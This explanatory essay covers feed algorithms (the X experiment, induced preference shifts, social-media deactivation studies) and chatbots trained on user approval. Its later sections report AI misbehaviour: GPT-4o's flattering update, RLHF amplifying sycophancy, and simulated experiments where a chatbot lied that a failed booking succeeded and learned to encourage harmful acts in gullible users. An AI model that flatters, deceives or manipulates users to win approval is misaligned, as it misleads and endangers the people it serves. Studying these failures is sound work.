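Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation, recruiting participants through the polling firm YouGov in July 2023. All were Americans who used X at least several times a month. X offered a "For you" feed, with posts selected and ordered by its algorithm, and a chronological "Following" feed. About 76% of the participants were using "For you", the default, and 24% had chosen "Following". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using. At the end of the summer, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

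This design amounts to two experiments. It measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
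| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That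 part of the experiment had about three times as many participants, so it should have detected a reversal of the same size.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In both cases, the combined measure moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. Well-being did not change either. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

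### The accounts people kept following

To explain why the effect went only one way, the researchers compared the content of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% versus 14.6%) and of posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%), but a smaller share from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

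People who switched the algorithm on began following some of the accounts it showed them, particularly those of conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before, so their chronological feed still showed them much of what they had found through the algorithm.

The researchers checked this in the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in those of people who had stayed chronological throughout. The feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end.

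The table also shows that, on most of the political questions, people who had been using the algorithm all along gave much the same answers as those who had just switched it on. We would expect this if the algorithm had changed the long-time users' opinions before the experiment began.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The experiment cannot rule this out because users' initial feeds were not randomly assigned.

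If the explanation is right, switching to a chronological feed on X does not undo what the algorithm has already done, because the new feed still draws on accounts that earlier predictions helped the user choose. The user would have to go through the list and unfollow the accounts they no longer want. The same would apply to anyone who uses the legal right to switch off profiling.

### The earlier test on Facebook and Instagram

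Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

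Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the experiment could not have detected influence that came before it. Suppose that years of using an algorithmic feed have moved everyone from 50 to 53 on some scale of political opinion. Half of them now switch to a chronological feed but keep following the same accounts, and both halves stay at 53. The difference between the groups is zero, which is the correct effect of switching off, but it does not include the three-point shift that both groups had already made.

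The X data support this argument, because researchers who had recruited only people on the default feed would have found no political effect there either. The argument remains a hypothesis for Meta's platforms, where nobody has run the experiment on people who weren't already using the default feed. Algorithms may also have less influence over whom people connect with on Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives they already know.

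The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the research in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. He sees the change in opinions as a by-product of competition for attention. The same kind of ranking could favour the left in another country.

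### When a system changes what people want

A recommender can increase engagement by finding posts that better suit a person's tastes, or by changing those tastes to suit the posts it has. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues study the second possibility in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), where an induced preference shift is a change in what users want caused by the recommender's choices. They model a post's value to a user as the dot product of a vector for the user and a vector for the post, as in matrix factorisation, but the user's vector changes in response to what she sees.

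A hypothetical feed offers mild gardening posts and gripping political ones. A user's taste for gardening is 0.8 and her taste for politics is 0.3. A gardening post produces engagement equal to half her taste for gardening, or 0.40 points, while a political post produces engagement equal to her full taste for politics, or 0.30 points. Each political post she sees raises her taste for politics by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.8.

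A short-sighted system, which maximises only her next response, shows her gardening every time and scores 8 points from 20 posts. A far-sighted system shows her politics. It scores less on the first two posts, but her taste reaches the limit by the eleventh, and the system finishes the 20 posts with 13.25 points. Judged by her original tastes, the political posts would score 6 points and the gardening posts 8.

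Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, can produce this strategy whenever it increases the reward, even if no engineer intends it. Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users. They scored the posts each system showed against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

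| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would choose the far-sighted system, although its users would earlier have seen no value in what it showed them. The penalty largely prevents this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, and it is only about 8% compared with the short-sighted system. But it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised far-sighted system, which a company would be much less willing to accept.

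The researchers designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from shifting users' preferences. It therefore shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on a real platform. Changes in taste are also not always harmful, as when someone comes to love opera or loses interest in gossip. The penalty applies to any unfamiliar shift, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this will sometimes include harmless ones.

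The X experiment provides some of the evidence that the simulation lacks. In real users, an algorithmic feed raised engagement, changed opinions and altered whom people followed. But the experiment does not show that engagement rose because people's preferences had changed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so they may have held people's attention from the first day.

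The experiment also does not show that X's system plans ahead. X's ranking model predicts immediate responses, so it is closer to the short-sighted recommender, which also shifted preferences in the simulation, though less strongly. A more direct test would show the same posts to people who had spent seven weeks on one feed or the other and measure whether those on the algorithmic feed had become easier to engage.

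### Paying people to leave

Someone who leaves a platform loses both the ranking and the accounts she follows. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of leaving Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts. Of the 61% who named less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and used the rest as a control group.

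Leaving freed an average of an hour a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, about 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because people's views on policy moved closer together. Their knowledge of the news also fell, by 0.19 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues think their own findings may explain why leaving has political effects when a chronological feed has none, since only leaving removes the accounts people follow.

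About 80% of those who had left agreed that leaving Facebook had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they were spending 22% less time on the Facebook app than the control group. But only 5% still had their accounts deactivated nine weeks after the experiment ended.

Two of the same economists later helped lead a much larger experiment, in partnership with Meta, before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after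 the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

These improvements are small compared with that of the average psychological intervention in one review, which improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It combines its results with those of earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. Most of this research comes from the United States and Western Europe. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan a worldwide experiment, following pilots with 894 people in three countries.

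The 2020 experiment also tracked some participants' phone use. They spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook on other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, so their total phone time did not fall. Participants could also keep using WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta owns, so they could leave a feed and still use the company's products.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

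The deactivation experiments measure what happens when one person leaves while her friends stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what people would want if everyone could leave together. In 2023, they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Participants knew the researchers might carry out their choices with real money, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

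| Arrangement | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Wants to be paid $55 | Wants to be paid $47 |
| Quit after the researchers have asked other participating students to quit | Wants to be paid $39 | Wants to be paid $37 |
| All participating students quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would demand money to quit the app while others kept using it, but would pay to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which a person is better off using the product than being left out, but would be even better off if nobody used it.

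We can use their formulas to calculate the cost of being left out. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, having TikTok on campus and using it is worth −$24 to the average user. She would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must be worth −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79. The company can infer from her activity that she prefers using TikTok to being left out, but not that she would rather nobody used it.

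Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence, while many others were glad it existed. Users' less formal answers also differed from their monetary ones. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the same experiment by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. For TikTok, that is just over half the share implied by users' choices about money.

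The students were also valuing an event that might never happen, because the researchers had promised a mass deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university. The students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, which suggests that doubt made the estimates smaller. The same exercise with map apps found no trap, so the method does not produce a negative answer for every popular app.

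Sunstein (2026) points out in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that people demand far more money to stop using social media than they would pay to use it. The large sums they demand are therefore poor evidence that they are happy using it.

### What a departed user leaves in the data

As in a data strike, a person who quits stops supplying new data, but the model keeps what it learned from the old data unless the company retrains it. If Gus, the fictitious film fan, closed his account, his rating of *Braveheart* would still affect predictions for other viewers.

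A user's departure is also data. Companies call the loss of users churn, and their engineers can train a model to predict it using old user histories labelled by whether each person later left. The model can then identify current users who behave as earlier leavers did, and the company can try to keep them, for example by showing them fewer advertisements. In that case the system has absorbed one person's exit by using it to retain someone else.

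A label that marks a user as having left doesn't record why they left, and Hirschman made the same point about exits in general. The departure can also come too late to serve as a warning, because in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's visits may grow longer right up to the moment they quit.

When dissatisfied users leave, new data over-represents people who like the feed. Suppose a platform has 1,000 equally active users, of whom 600 rate it 8 out of 10 and 400 rate it 3. The average rating is 6. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average among the remaining 800 rises to 6.75, although no one's rating has changed. The dissatisfied users' share of new training data falls from 40% to 25%.

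This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain. A personalised ranker can still rely on a long-standing user's own history, but it has little to go on for newcomers except how other people behaved, so the bias matters more for them. If most people who disliked angry posts have left, the system will overestimate how many newcomers want such posts. Some of those newcomers may then leave too, which would bias the next set of data further.

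Companies can correct for this by tracking everyone who was using the platform when a change began and counting those who leave as having zero use. Researchers face the same problem. In the X experiment, 22.7% of people asked to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could stay on the same feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much this difference could have distorted their results and concluded that it did not explain them.

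### Can a platform absorb an exit?

Quitting seems to be the hardest response to absorb, because a company cannot show advertisements to someone who never opens its feed, even if it predicted that they would leave. People leaving can also push a company to change its ranking objective when complaints have not. Fear of losing users helped bring about Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, although the formula went on to reward angry comments.

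A company can also try to win back the people who leave. It can email them about posts they have missed, and an account that someone has only deactivated is easy to restore. In the 2020 experiment, participants could reactivate theirs at any time by logging in. Participants in the 2018 experiment had agreed to take a paid break of four weeks, and most had probably never planned to leave Facebook for good. The fact that only 5% were still off it nine weeks after the experiment is therefore weak evidence that users are easy to win back. Those who returned used Facebook less afterwards, which is better evidence of a lasting loss to the company.

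Network effects are a large part of why people return, because a platform becomes harder to stay away from as more of a person's friends use it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished Instagram did not exist why they still used it, and 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Among TikTok users who wished TikTok did not exist, 40% gave the same reason.

According to the 2026 brief, this gives companies an incentive to make things worse for people who stay away. For people without an account, TikTok hides the comments on videos and X hides full threads. Such restrictions may have other purposes, but they make leaving harder and don't improve the product. The brief suggests that regulators could examine them and also change the default number and type of notifications.

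If leaving a platform is harder when other people stay, it should be easier for people who leave as a group. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, when the United States was about to ban TikTok in January 2025. They asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much they would need to be paid to give up another app, either if they alone had to leave TikTok or if the ban removed everyone. The users valued Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat more under the ban than if they left alone. Snapchat, which people use mainly for messages, hardly gained value when only one person left TikTok, but it became a substitute when everyone had to find somewhere else to talk.

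A group can move its social life to another app, which one person cannot do. Collective exit is therefore a greater threat to the platform that loses the group, but a competitor may benefit. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, their use of other social apps rose by 8.6 minutes, compared with roughly 1 to 4 minutes in some earlier studies of people who left on their own. The challenge had no randomised control group, so other causes may have contributed to the increase. Two of the researchers own shares in NOMO, a company that organises collective breaks from social media and supplied data for the study.

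## Chatbots trained on user approval

Someone who quits a feed leaves no explanation in the data, whereas a chatbot's users can explain an objection in plain words and get a reply. But much of a chatbot's training relies on a simpler signal, whether people approve of its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave users' approval a larger role in training its model GPT-4o, then withdrew the updated version within days because it flattered people. Four months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested.

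### One score for many raters

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers then train it to give answers that people prefer, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

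probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose a user describes a business plan. Answer A praises it, answer B lists its flaws, and 60% of raters prefer A. A reward model that fits this split scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap records the disagreement accurately, since the 60% can be calculated from it. But a chatbot that maximises the score will give answer A every time, including to the 40% who would rather hear about the flaws.

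In practice, developers limit how far this training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot used to give answers A and B equally often, ideal training would make it give A 1.5^β times as often as B, where β is the strength of the optimisation.

| β | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split, but this does not help the minority much. It gives out the two answers at random, so only 52% of users get the one they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone gets A. To do better, it would need information about which users prefer which answer.

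Reward models usually lack some of the information that affects users' ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of them come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. If 80% of students would lose one point of value from reading about the grants and 20% would gain twenty, students would gain 3.2 points on average, even though four in five would prefer an answer that left the grants out.

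Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that disagrees strongly, although two per rater can under some assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, like the film viewer who pretended to like only horror.

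Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of these prompts. A model that learned a range and used a score near the bottom of it did so for 13%, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. A wide range alerts developers to disagreement, but they still have to decide whose preferences to follow. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) discusses training a separate reward model for each group of raters, and warns that people's preferences may not fit stable groups.

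### The flattering update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added these ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, alongside changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

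Before launch, the model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives were increasingly concerned about a chatbot that praised almost any idea, however harmful. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

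The ratings had not captured objections to how the model behaved over time. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, and a user can enjoy each compliment yet come to distrust a chatbot that compliments everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model describes the same risk in feeds.

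OpenAI says it relied on early usage, internal signals and user feedback when it decided to withdraw the update, without saying how much each counted. Thumbs-down ratings may have played a part, but the company also thanked everyone who had spoken up. In Hirschman's terms, users had conveyed through voice what the approval ratings left out. Some users wanted more than a rollback. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the company's explanation had avoided the main issue, manipulation, and that a Twitter post was not accountability.

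After the complaints, OpenAI changed how it judges its models. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and block a model over its behaviour even if it did well in user tests. In Cunningham and colleagues' scheme, this changes the launch criteria, which are one level above the weights in the formula. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, although, as with recommenders, a company may end up measuring that by how much people use the product.

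### Why approval favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examined whether the problem goes beyond one company's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

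The reward models therefore scored truthful answers higher in most cases. To test the effect of optimisation, the researchers had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, and the optimisation became stronger, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement tended to score higher, and less often on the others.

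For example, suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With β = 2, training raises the rate of agreement to 65%. If the developers subtract one point from each agreeing answer, the rate stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents an increase also changes the rest of the chatbot's behaviour the least. They did not train a chatbot with the penalty. Using it requires software that can reliably detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the answer only implies agreement.

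They also conjecture that training produces more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions. If they are right, more user ratings would not correct the bias.

### Experiments with simulated users

Several months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how harmful training on users' ratings could be. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

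In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, and they could not see what the tool had done. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

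In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Gullible or dependent users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded it for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75% of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, because their questions did not resemble conversations with the vulnerable users.

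Williams and colleagues wrote the gullible users' weakness into the simulation and used small models that are now old. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial chatbots learn it. The researchers also identify a risk specific to personalisation. A chatbot normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But it may know a great deal about a user, particularly if it remembers earlier conversations, so it could learn tricks that work on particular kinds of user. The researchers suggest that people could unintentionally train a chatbot to behave harmfully only towards users who share their profile. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

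### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In a Reddit question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many users asked for the old model back. He soon agreed to let paying subscribers choose it, and said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, calls this concession the only victory of the campaign to save GPT-4o.

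The protesters had various reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. Others found GPT-5 condescending, or believed on principle that users should choose their own model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who missed "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning, and English speakers who thought the new model was worse at reasoning.

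Even after GPT-4o returned, users who selected it did not always get it. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Like Instagram's automatic return to the profiled feed, this overrode a deliberate choice, though OpenAI presented it as a safety measure. OpenAI also faced pressure in the other direction, as several families sued it from August onwards and seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations.

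In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that protesters' feedback had directly shaped two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A petition objected that the 0.1% figure was misleading, because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The objection has merit because the figure measures use under those conditions, just as early use of Meta's chronological feed partly reflected how often the app switched away from it. Since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

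OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so the concession did not last long in its original form. Later models may reflect what OpenAI learned from the protest. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o in their own software, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last dated text versions on 14 January 2027.

The campaigners gradually asked for less. They first wanted the model back, then an end to silent switching, then the release of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) so that others could run it. In July 2026, a coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. By October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' requests. Its rival Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model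 it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users were making similar complaints in November 2026 about the retirement of GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model.

### Whom should OpenAI have honoured?

The complaints about GPT-4o's flattery and the later demands for its return concerned different versions of the model. The April complaints were about an update that OpenAI withdrew within days, while the coalition that wants GPT-4o's weights has asked for the version from March 2025, before that update. Still, the update does not entirely explain the model's reputation for flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style.

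People in April objected to a default that OpenAI had changed for everyone, while those in August asked to keep an option. A company can satisfy both groups by making the default honest and letting people choose another style. In the 60/40 example, letting users choose also gives the chatbot information the reward model lacks about who prefers which answer.

This solution fails when the agreeable model harms the people who choose it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic's argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. GPT-4o may have changed what some users wanted, as the recommenders did in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. But a model that helped people would also have loyal defenders, so loyalty alone cannot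 show whether GPT-4o helped or harmed its users. Evidence about how they fared over time would be more useful.

OpenAI was therefore right to act on the April complaints, and it had good reason to restore access to GPT-4o in August, at least for people who had built their work around it. The best argument for ending that access is the possible harm to vulnerable users, not low usage. It also matters whether users valued GPT-4o's warmth or its agreement. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose applies only when an answer endorses a false belief, so a chatbot trained with it could stay friendly while telling someone they are wrong. OpenAI's warmth settings might offer something similar, but the campaign continued after their release, so they evidently did not satisfy everyone.

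### What happens to a stated reason

A user can tell a chatbot, "Stop praising my plans and tell me what's wrong with them", and the chatbot can comply in its next answer. ChatGPT users can also save such a request as a custom instruction, so that it can affect later conversations. Feeds have only recently begun to accept requests in plain language, with the help of language models.

A chatbot may also give in to a mistaken objection. In a second test by Shapira and colleagues, the user replied to the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reward models favoured agreement with the user's error slightly more often than when the user made a tentative suggestion. A user who wrongly objects may therefore get an apology and a false answer, and then give it a thumbs-up. In that case the system has recorded the objection and acted on it, and the rating rewards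 it for misinforming the user.

A request that changes one user's conversations does not by itself change how the company trains its next model. If the user presses thumbs-down because the praise seemed insincere, the rating does not record that reason. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can also train chatbots on written criticism, but that the standard reward model learns from comparisons. Someone at the company has to read the complaints, decide that they describe a real fault, and turn them into a test, a rule or new training examples. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy before April 2025, but the company did not yet require new models to pass a test for it.
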